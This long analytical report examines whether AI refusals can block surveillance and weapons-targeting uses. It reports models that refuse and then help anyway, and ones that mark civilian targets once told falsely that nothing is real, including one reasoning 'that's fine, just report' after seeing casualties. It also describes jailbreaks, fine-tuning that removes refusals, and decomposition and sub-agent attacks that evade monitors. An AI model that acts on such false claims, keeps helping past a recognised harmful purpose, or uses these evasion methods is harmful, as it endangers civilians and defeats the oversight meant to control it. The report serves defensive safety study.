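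ChatGPT sometimes refused and helped in the same answer. Asked in plain words about a government tool for suppressing protest, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would find the organisers. Hussain found three refusals that came with code, all in response to jailbreaks, and a fourth among the retries. In all four, the code did a narrower or safer version of the job, which Hussain still considers harmful. This kind of failure seems to be rare, at least for code, but it is easy to miss. Two standard scoring programs, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, gave all four answers low scores for harm, probably because the answers looked like refusals.

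These percentages are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain built the prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT itself and kept kinds of jailbreak that had worked in the early rounds, which should push the success rate up. Hussain also says that the set is not a representative sample. The study tested a single system, ran each prompt once and had one person label the answers yes or no, so a vague outline counted the same as working code. Two other models, used as judges, agreed with the human labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, which gives some confidence in the labels but doesn't address the choice of prompts.

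The difference between 60% and 73% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to seven prompts, which chance could easily produce, and the two halves of the prompt set contained different requests. The retries are a better comparison because the request stayed the same, but some of the 8 successful retries might have worked without the jailbreak text.

The study also provides little evidence of how much the help added. Hussain accepts that much of the material is available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT makes it more usable by bringing it together and adapting it to the user's situation. That is plausible, but nobody in the study tried the same tasks with a search engine. The model used is also out of date, since OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and has since released GPT-6 models.

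According to Hussain, SocialHarmBench, which Pandey and colleagues published in 2026, contains 585 prompts covering 34 countries and seven sociopolitical categories, including surveillance and monitoring. Pandey and colleagues tested several open-weight and consumer models with several types of attack and used automatic scoring. They excluded every prompt that could plausibly be harmless, so a helpful answer is a clear failure. But this also excludes most of what an analyst at an agency would ask, such as a request to clean a location table, the first step of the records example.

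Compliance rates also depend on how answers are scored, so rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Hussain scored ChatGPT's answers with the two programs used for SocialHarmBench. HarmBench classified 61.5% of the answers as harmful compliance, compared with 66.4% in Hussain's own reading, and StrongREJECT gave an average score of 38 out of 100.

### Marking military targets

The red line on autonomous weapons has the same problem as the one on surveillance. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tests whether models will do a narrow job inside a weapons system. The testing company tried 14 models from eight developers in three settings, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

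In the first, the models marked targets in drone images. Most came from an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine with almost 200 camera views. These showed soldiers and vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. In the second, the models reported whether people were visible below a drone. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then received a picture of the result. In the third, Vals AI used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

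The researchers gave the models each task both as written and with a false claim that nothing real was at stake. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so after the false claim. The drone figures below come from *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), and the school figures come from EconoTimes, with 32 trials per condition.

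| Model | Task | As it was | With the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Marks at least one target in drone images | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marks at least one target in drone images | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marks the school | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marks the school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marks the school | 0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marks the school | 69% | 72% |

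Wilkins reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of the drone trials without any false claim. In the second setting, most models continued after seeing casualties. In its reasoning before one report, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the picture seemed to show casualties and added "that's fine, just report". No classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests, so any resistance came from the models.

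The school results depend on both a model's willingness to mark targets and its ability to recognise a school from above. Claude Opus 5.5 may have mistaken the building for part of the military complex. The OpenAI models' zeros probably reflect refusals more than better recognition, because the same models often marked the school once they agreed to do the task. Vals AI didn't measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and didn't reproduce a US military workflow. General-purpose models were also still too slow and too large for live targeting, as EconoTimes notes, though someone could use them to label footage to train a smaller system.

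Marking a target doesn't in itself cross Anthropic's red line on lethal autonomous warfare. The models didn't decide whether to strike, a decision they typically refuse to make. Their answer would be the same whether an officer checked each marked target or a drone fired at it with no human involved. Anthropic said that the tested examples broke its rules, according to EconoTimes, but those rules don't help if the model doesn't recognise a prohibited use.

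OpenAI's October revision comes close to addressing the false claim. GPT should now treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". As Mowshowitz points out, it is odd to mention only side effects, since a strike on a marked target is the direct effect. The exception also seems to let a user override the rule by telling GPT to treat the effects as simulated.

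### Missing rules and broken rules

Training had made GPT-6 Astra reluctant to mark targets, but a false claim it couldn't check removed most of that reluctance, and its rate rose from 6% to 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school about equally often with or without the false claim, so there was almost no refusal for the claim to overcome. Its training had apparently given it no rule against the task, or one too vague to apply.

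The same distinction applies to the ChatGPT study. The 8 refusals that a jailbreak text overcame look like broken rules, and the 14 that held show that a trained refusal can survive at least one attack, though a determined user would try more than one. But the 33 plain requests that ChatGPT answered involved no disguise, so better jailbreak resistance would not have stopped them. Either OpenAI had not trained the model to refuse such requests, or it had trained a rule that the model didn't apply to them. OpenAI may well have wanted the model to help with some of the 33, such as ordinary camera planning.

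Providers have put more work into dangers other than surveillance. Vals AI notes that most adversarial testing concerns cyberattacks and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and that the leading models have guardrails there. In Hussain's study, ChatGPT also refused disinformation requests more often than any other kind, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to refuse them. This suggests that surveillance refusals could improve with effort. But much of surveillance is ordinary data work and isn't suspicious in itself, as a request for a nerve agent is, so a provider would have to decide which surveillance tasks to forbid before it could write training examples.

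Cases outside these studies suggest the same gap. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, which it attributed to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. In Hussain's account of the case, the model appears to have helped before OpenAI stepped in. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that models in its own tests, asked to find the homes of anonymised social media users, regularly tried to identify them. Two Claude models searched genealogy or surname records because a user had mentioned a grandmother's surname in a memorial post. A company's own testers may face fewer restrictions than its customers, so these tests don't prove that the public versions would go as far. Still, Anthropic responded to this kind of misuse by adding classifiers, which suggests that it doesn't expect trained refusals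 to be enough.

For a government customer, gaps in what the model is trained to refuse probably matter more than jailbreaks. An analyst who believes the work is lawful has no reason to use a jailbreak and will ask for a scoring function in plain words, and the model may help without being tricked. If it refuses, the agency can complain to the provider, as the CDC did when the commercial version of Claude got in the way of its work, and ask for a version that doesn't refuse.

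## What fine-tuning does to trained refusals

An agency that can retrain its copy of a model can make it refuse less without asking the provider. A jailbreak works in one conversation, and the provider may later block it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so that copy refuses less for everyone who uses it afterwards, even if they type plain requests without a jailbreak. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

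### How harmless training weakens a refusal

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure that trained the model to refuse, but it measures error only on the new examples. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on 1,600 old questions from its analysts, each with a good answer. Every example trains the model to do what was asked, and none shows it declining. If the weights behind the refusals shift during fine-tuning, that shift doesn't count as an error.

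In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, without access to the weights. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary public data with no harmful content also weakened its refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against training it to refuse.

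Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same weakness. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the versions used an adapter, a small set of added weights that takes little compute to train. The table shows some of the results.

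| Model | Further training | Helped with harmful requests before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 general instructions with answers, adapter only | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same kinds of data, all weights | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 maths problems or medical exam questions, adapter only | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,600 general instructions with answers, adapter only | 2.1% | 13–22% |
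| Ministral-8B | 1,600 general instructions with answers, adapter only | 24% | 46–92% |

The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to give a plan after training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after training on the same number of maths problems. Maths isn't reliably safe, though, since it raised the rate of harmful responses in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that maths problems substantially damaged refusals in the same Llama model that kept them in Cao's experiments. The two studies probably differ in training settings or safety tests, which suggests that the data alone can't be used to predict whether a model's refusals will survive.

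Cao and colleagues also looked at why the refusals weakened. Using the numbers the original model computes while processing a request, they fitted a simple formula to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same formula to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it separated the two groups as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the typical separation fell to 38% of the original in the versions with weakened refusals and to 87% in the others.

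This counts against forgetting as the explanation. The model still contains the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on how the answer starts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing, which would also explain why refusals can be recovered. Cao's formula shows what information the model's numbers contain, but not whether the model uses it.

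### Who can change the weights

| Arrangement | Who runs the training | What the customer can change | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own fine-tuning service | The provider | The training examples and a few settings | Check the examples, test the result, shut it down |
| Weights on the customer's sealed network | Whoever controls the machines and the file | Everything, if it can read and copy the file; otherwise only the prompts | Very little until the customer wants an update |
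| Open weights | Anyone | Everything, including any filters that came with the model | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

The sealed network is the least clear case, because an agency can have a model on its premises without holding the weights. A contractor may run the model and give analysts only a text prompt. The agency then needs the contractor's help to fine-tune the model, and the contractor may need the provider's help if the provider has locked the weights file. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model deployed there, but that doesn't show whether the department or a contractor could alter it.

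### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive hostile fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the original training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them hardened by such methods, against nine kinds of tampering. It searched for the most damaging version of each attack but discarded any that made the model lose more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's pre-attack score on the knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18, partly because the model no longer gave answers in the requested format.

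Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of them hold for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. A defence has to work against attackers who adapt to it, but its developers usually test only some of the possible attacks.

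### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the topic than models trained on unfiltered data, but just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand.

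Later work has improved on this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Its largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered whole documents and also trained the model at regular intervals to get medical text wrong. In a model with about a billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. That is still little training at this size, only 2.1 million tokens of medical papers, or roughly 1.5 million words.

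Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much of the protection comes from the missing knowledge. They converted the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models into a mathematically equivalent form that gives the same answers but learns at a different speed. After a 293-step attack, the converted filtered model got 69% of its training questions right, about the same as the unfiltered model in its original form. On new questions, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%, but with only three runs per model, that gap could be due to chance. The results show that slow recovery in one test doesn't guarantee slow recovery in another, though an attack this short can't show that filtering is useless.

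A simpler way around filtering is to give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, blocked this until the researchers also fine-tuned the models, and no defence they tried withstood the passage and fine-tuning together.

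### Why surveillance is different

Knowledge of how to make a pathogen sits in a limited set of documents, and a model trained without them can still write emails and software. Surveillance relies mostly on skills that the model needs for everything else, and every step of the records example uses them. If these skills have to stay, a provider can only train the model's disposition to refuse, which fine-tuning changes very easily. A trained refusal would then be a much weaker barrier to surveillance than a model's lack of knowledge is to making a pathogen.

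There is reasonably good evidence that keeping a model ignorant of a subject by filtering its training data works for small models and for subjects with their own literature. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can separate closely intertwined skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

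These filtering experiments all concerned biology or medicine, so the claim that surveillance skills have to stay rests on reasoning. The experiments do give an idea of the side effects, though. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the error on medical questions rose by 4.09, and the error on biology questions, the closest subject they wanted to keep, rose by 0.59. Surveillance skills are much closer to skills worth keeping than medicine is to biology. A hospital that merges duplicate patient records needs the same matching code as an agency that profiles the population, so removing that skill from a model would affect both uses.

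A provider could still remove some specialised material, such as manuals for interception equipment or facts about particular people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of the model's early training data. This makes it harder to get someone's address out of the model, but it doesn't help in the records example, because the analyst supplies the addresses.

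The claim that dispositions are easy to change has the most evidence behind it, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Alignment Pretraining*. They added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to a model's early training, as about 1% of the text. When the model then had to choose between two actions in situations involving things like deception or seeking power, it picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. After both models went through the same later safety training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. The effect also survived harmless fine-tuning.

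So a disposition that a model acquires early in training may last longer than a refusal added at the end. A provider could try the same with stories in which AI systems decline to help with mass surveillance. But Tice and colleagues tested how a model says it would behave itself, not whether it refuses a user who asks for a scoring function. A disposition that survives harmless training also won't necessarily survive an attack.

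Surveillance refusals may be even easier to remove than the refusals in these experiments. Cao and colleagues used openly harmful requests, such as the bank robbery, whereas ChatGPT helped with most of Hussain's plain surveillance requests without any fine-tuning. The training data is also easier to get. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be finding good text, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for a set of harmless substitute documents and tests. An intelligence agency already has plenty of the data analysis examples it would need to train a model to stop refusing that work.

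### Whether this is cheap for an agency

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien's much longer attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. These figures come from small models, and attacking a leading commercial model would take far more hardware. But a model's size doesn't seem to protect its refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 64 harmful examples, and it scored 0.93 for harmfulness, higher than the 8-billion-weight Llama model after the same kind of attack.

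An agency without the weights can't run the training itself, whatever the price. It can upload examples to the provider's fine-tuning service, if there is one, ask the provider for a model that refuses less, or use an open-weight model instead. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A model that old is probably good enough for cleaning tables and ranking files. They also count thousands of open-weight models that people have already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and an agency that downloads one of these needs no fine-tuning skills.

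Lack of staff is a smaller obstacle, since an agency can hire a contractor, as the department did when it got Claude through Palantir. But the agency can't easily keep the job secret. Stripping the refusals from a model creates invoices and involves engineers and probably a lawyer, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. For a democratic government, this may be a stronger deterrent than the computing bill.

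Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident, which carries no such risk of exposure. An agency might fine-tune a model on its analysts' old questions and answers to teach it the house style. That data would be close to the kind that did the most harm in Cao's experiments, and the model could lose its refusals without anyone intending it or noticing.

### What a provider can do

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can screen the training examples, which should catch openly harmful ones. But Qi and colleagues also broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, and Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised training data as an unsolved problem. Screening also can't help when the examples that weaken refusals are actually harmless. Screening for surveillance would be even harder, because the examples can be ordinary data work.

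The provider can also change the training method. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports how likely five models were to open with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut that probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. With a protective method during the same training, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.77. This is a large improvement, though a model can open with an apology and then help anyway. The method also works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, so it helps on the provider's own service but not against a customer who holds the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

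Retesting the model after fine-tuning is the most practical step. The provider has to do it for every new version, because rates of harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points when Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random choices. For a surveillance red line, the test should include pairs of requests, such as the port investigation and its population-wide counterpart, so that it also shows whether the model has started refusing lawful work. On a sealed network the provider can't run the test itself. It could give the customer a set of requests and ask for the results, though a customer that had removed the refusals on purpose could send back old results.

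Before an open release, the provider has to test what others could turn the model into. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends first subjecting the model to hostile fine-tuning and judging it by the worst result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. For surveillance, the result is fairly predictable because the model already has the skills and fine-tuning will remove its refusals. The provider would therefore be deciding whether to accept that anyone can use the model for surveillance.

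Alternatively, the provider can withhold the weights, for example by offering the model only through a cloud service it controls. This is the only one of these measures that stops a customer from rewriting the refusals. But the provider has to do it before delivery, and a military customer that needs the model on a network with no outside connection may not accept it. If the model runs on such a network, the provider has to rely on the host to keep the weights file locked, and the host may be working for the customer.

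## Whether a model can recognise the aggregate purpose of a task

Even if nobody tampers with the weights, a trained refusal works only when the model can tell that a use is forbidden. This is easy when the user states the purpose, but much harder in the records example, where the analyst asks for six ordinary data tasks and the harm comes from their combined effect.

### Facts, inference and action

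The aggregate purpose of a project's tasks is what they achieve together, which may differ from what the person typing intends. An analyst who writes one routine for a population-wide programme may sincerely believe that it is for the port investigation. A red line applies whatever the customer intends, so the model has to work out what the finished system will do, using the customer's apparent intent only as evidence.

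A model can help with a forbidden project for any of three reasons. It may lack the facts that would reveal the purpose, it may have the facts but fail to infer the purpose, or it may infer the purpose and help anyway. Training can make the model better at inferring the purpose and get it to refuse, but it can't supply facts missing from the conversation.

All three failures probably occur in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian operator used Claude to build phishing pages and malware, and split the projects into requests that each looked like harmless web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the operator spread the work over smaller sessions, presumably because each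 session contained fewer of the facts.

Two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked for complete tools. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, collected the identities of social media users. This looks more like a failure of inference, since the purpose of such a tool is easier to recognise than that of a web page.

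In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. When the user prompted it again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for control. The model had apparently recognised the purpose the first time and then helped anyway. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

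### The records example, step by step

In the table, the analyst is building the population-wide version and neither explains it nor lies about it. For each step, the table shows what that step reveals alone and what it adds for a model that has also seen the earlier steps.

| Step | Alone | After the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean the location table | Device numbers, times and places across the country, as an advertising firm might hold | Nothing more |
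| 2. Match it to a second dataset | A file with the names and addresses of nearly all adults | The match will turn anonymous phones into named people |
| 3. Write a scoring function | A count of visits to certain kinds of place, perhaps without clear labels | Each score will belong to a named adult whom nobody has called a suspect |
| 4. Summarise one person's file | One resident's movements in detail, as in an ordinary investigation | The resident comes from a file of everybody |
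| 5. Rank all the files | A routine that sorts a table by one column | The routine will order some 260 million people by where they go |
| 6. Run the whole every night | A scheduled job | The ranking will continue with no end date |

If all six steps come in one session, the model has all the information in the right-hand column. By step 3 it has most of what it needs to recognise the task's purpose, if the labels are clear. It still has no information about who will receive the ranking or whether any court or law authorises it.

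If the analyst opens six sessions, each copy of the model gets only what is in the middle column, unless the product carries notes between conversations. Step 4 then looks the most intrusive because it concerns one identifiable person, even though it is almost the same in both versions of the project. The model might therefore refuse the detective at the port but help sort the nationwide table. Splitting the work also removes evidence that the lawful project is legitimate, such as the court order with 40 names and the instruction to delete all other rows.

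The provider may still be able to link six sessions, depending on what data it keeps and whether it knows they come from the same customer. If the analyst uses several accounts, the provider first has to discover that they belong to the same person. If the analyst uses models from several companies, each company has only part of the project, and the whole exists only on the analyst's computer.

### How far the evidence can go

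Bayes' rule sets a limit on what any model can conclude from these facts:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a project is forbidden rather than lawful, before the model has seen any of the work. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a particular request in a forbidden project divided by the probability of getting it in a lawful one. The posterior odds are the odds that the project is forbidden after the model has taken the request into account.

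If a request, such as one to remove duplicate rows, is equally likely in both kinds of project, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A more intelligent model can't do better, because the request contains nothing that distinguishes the two projects. Intelligence helps when the text contains a clue that a weaker model would miss. For example, a strong model might notice that the coordinates labelled "site type 4" are all squares where people hold demonstrations.

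Suppose that customers who want help with location data have one forbidden project for every 10,000 lawful ones. The ratios below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Ratio if the model sees only this step | Ratio if it has seen the earlier steps | Odds in one session, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2. Match | 5 | 5 | 1 to 2,000 |
| 3. Score | 4 | 20 | 1 to 100 |
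| 4. Summarise | 1 | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 5. Rank | 1 | 5 | 1 to 20 |
| 6. Repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 to 20 |

The linked steps have a combined ratio of 5 × 20 × 5 = 500. This moves the odds from 1:10,000 to 1:20, or a probability of about 5%. Even after this large increase, 20 out of 21 projects that look like this one are lawful.

Step 3 shows why linking matters. Researchers count phones at demonstrations to study crowds, and marketing firms attach names to phones, so neither is strong evidence alone, but few lawful projects do both. When the work is split across six separate sessions, even the most revealing step, the match, only brings the odds to 1 to 2,000. If the analyst also hides the labels in step 3, the likelihood ratio for that step drops to about 1, and the odds are only 1 to 400 even when the steps are linked.

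The ratios can be multiplied only because each one takes the earlier steps into account. Someone who has matched phones to a file of all adults will probably go on to rank all adults, whatever the purpose, so a ratio of 5 at step 5 may be too high. Judges who apply the mosaic theory face a similar problem when they decide which police actions to combine.

The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. For a customer with one forbidden project per 100 lawful ones, the same evidence gives odds of 5 to 1, or an 83% probability, that the project is forbidden. A provider could tell the model that the customer is an intelligence agency, but the model would then assign a higher probability of a forbidden purpose to everything the agency does, including the port investigation.

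Some of the most important facts, such as the existence of a warrant, a target's nationality or the legal authority for a programme, may never appear in the text. When they do appear, they may be false. A claim about a court order is evidence that a project is lawful only to the extent that people with forbidden projects make it less often. If 90% of lawful analysts cite an order and 45% of the others do, the citation halves the odds that the project is forbidden. Once everyone has learned that citing an order works, the citation no longer helps the model distinguish between the two groups.

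Models don't seem to discount such claims enough, judging by the effect of a false claim in Vals AI's targeting tests. A court order that software could verify with the court would be far better evidence, but someone has to build that check outside the model.

### When the purpose is in plain view

Models sometimes fail even when they have the facts they need to recognise a task's purpose. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine edits to software whose code openly showed an authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database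 without questioning what the database was for.

The models had the facts, so they failed either to infer the purpose or to act on it, and a bug fix without comment does not show which. In one case Claude Opus 4.6 made the requested edit but flagged a significant concern about the code, so it had inferred the purpose and helped anyway. In a rare refusal, it declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents. Hall concludes that models "currently cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to", which goes further than these results, because some of the models may have understood the code. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared the scores with human ratings.

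The results no longer describe the newest models. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, later reported that Anthropic had started training and testing its models on the scenarios, and that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved. Live in the Future's undated blog post *The Alignment Tax* describes a later run with 20 models in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests. But training on a test makes a good score less informative, which is partly why Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret. A model that has learned to spot a social credit database may still miss the nightly ranking job in the records example, because that code can be written without any incriminating names.

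Hussain found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. It helped most often with prompts that combined several surveillance capabilities. Each of these prompts described the combined system in a single message, so ChatGPT had information about every part. Hussain interprets this as a failure to recognise "the additive risk of combining individually innocuous capabilities". However, there were only 12 such prompts, and differences in wording could account for the result.

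The closest real case to the population-wide records project is in Mali. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls and can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers.

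All of this work came from one subscriber, though it is unclear from Anthropic's description how much of it any single session contained. Someone reading the sessions together would have had little doubt about the purpose. Anthropic banned the account too late to stop the platform. Claude had designed the software, but the platform runs on local machines with local models and doesn't need Claude to operate.

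### Splitting a harmful goal into harmless parts

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that testing models one at a time can miss misuse that splits a task between them. They divided harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. A leading model with strong safety training did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without that training did the easy but malicious ones. Together, the models produced hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and similar material far more often than either did alone. The leading model never had to produce anything malicious, so better refusal training wouldn't have helped.

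*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem in plain question answering, where a series of safe-looking responses can leak harmful information. Researchers now use the term "decomposition attack" for deliberately splitting up a harmful goal.

Later work turned to detection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes stateful defences, which store a user's past requests and answers and assess them together. If together they suggest misuse, the provider blocks only that user. This works only if the user keeps the same account or the provider can recognise them some other way.

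In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much it helps to read the whole sequence of requests. They took 582 harmful projects and 583 harmless ones from a dataset by Chen and colleagues. Each harmful project had three to thirteen requests, typically seven. The open-weight model Gemma 4 acted as the assistant and simulated the results of its tools. Monitors scored the conversations for suspicion from 1 to 10 as they unfolded, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that no more than 10% of harmless conversations triggered it.

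They also checked when the first alarm came. In one conversation, the assistant drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm counts as well timed if it comes between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, here messages 25 and 68.

| What the monitor does | Harmful projects caught | Caught with a well-timed first alarm |
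|---|---|---|
| Reads only the assistant's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the assistant's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes passages from everything so far, then scores the quotes | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole sequence clearly helps to catch harmful projects, but the monitors were poor at identifying when the harm began. Almost all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. In the records example, an alarm at step 1 would be useless because the port investigation starts with the same step.

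The monitors also reacted to how harmful a conversation sounded. When the assistant refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitor models still raised a false alarm in 28% to 48% of cases. They could also miss harmful surveillance work, because sorting a table doesn't sound harmful.

A monitor that catches 96% of forbidden projects and flags 10% of lawful ones has a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with about 8 for the monitor that reads one message at a time. If only one project in 10,000 is forbidden, the odds that a project flagged by the better monitor is forbidden are still about 1 to 1,000. To reach the ratio of 500 assumed earlier, a monitor that catches half of the forbidden projects could flag only 0.1% of the lawful ones.

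Even these results may be too optimistic for surveillance. The harmful projects had goals like stealing passwords, so they probably contained stronger clues than a data project would. Gemma also wrote all the assistant's messages, and AI models labelled where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

More text doesn't always improve judgement either. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when given less text. They also cite Hills and colleagues, who had an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Giving monitors more history wasn't enough to catch it, and the only monitor that did tracked how suspicion built up across the changes.

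### Agents and sub-agents

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Agents can work on a project for hours with little human input, which changes what the model sees.

An agent that carries out the whole records project has to open the tables, so it would find out how many people they cover and that there is no list of suspects. It might also find the file that explains what "site type 4" means, or the address to which the ranking is sent each night. An agency that wants one agent to do everything can hardly hide the project from it. The likelihood ratio could then be much higher than 500, and a refusal would disrupt the agency more because the agency would lose its whole workforce at once.

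But the agent may learn the decisive fact only after it has written most of the software. A long project can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at one time. The agent then continues from summaries, and a summary of the code may leave out whom the code is about.

The advantage disappears when a coordinating model divides the job among sub-agents, each a fresh model instance that receives only its own instructions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a system for difficult hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. The coordinator was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the sub-agents were copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. The coordinator received the goal and described each piece of work to the sub-agents as ordinary engineering.

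Gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises with a standard agent setup, but 37% to 40% with the sub-agents. A standard monitor that read one sub-agent's conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught almost all the attacks that split the work within a single conversation.

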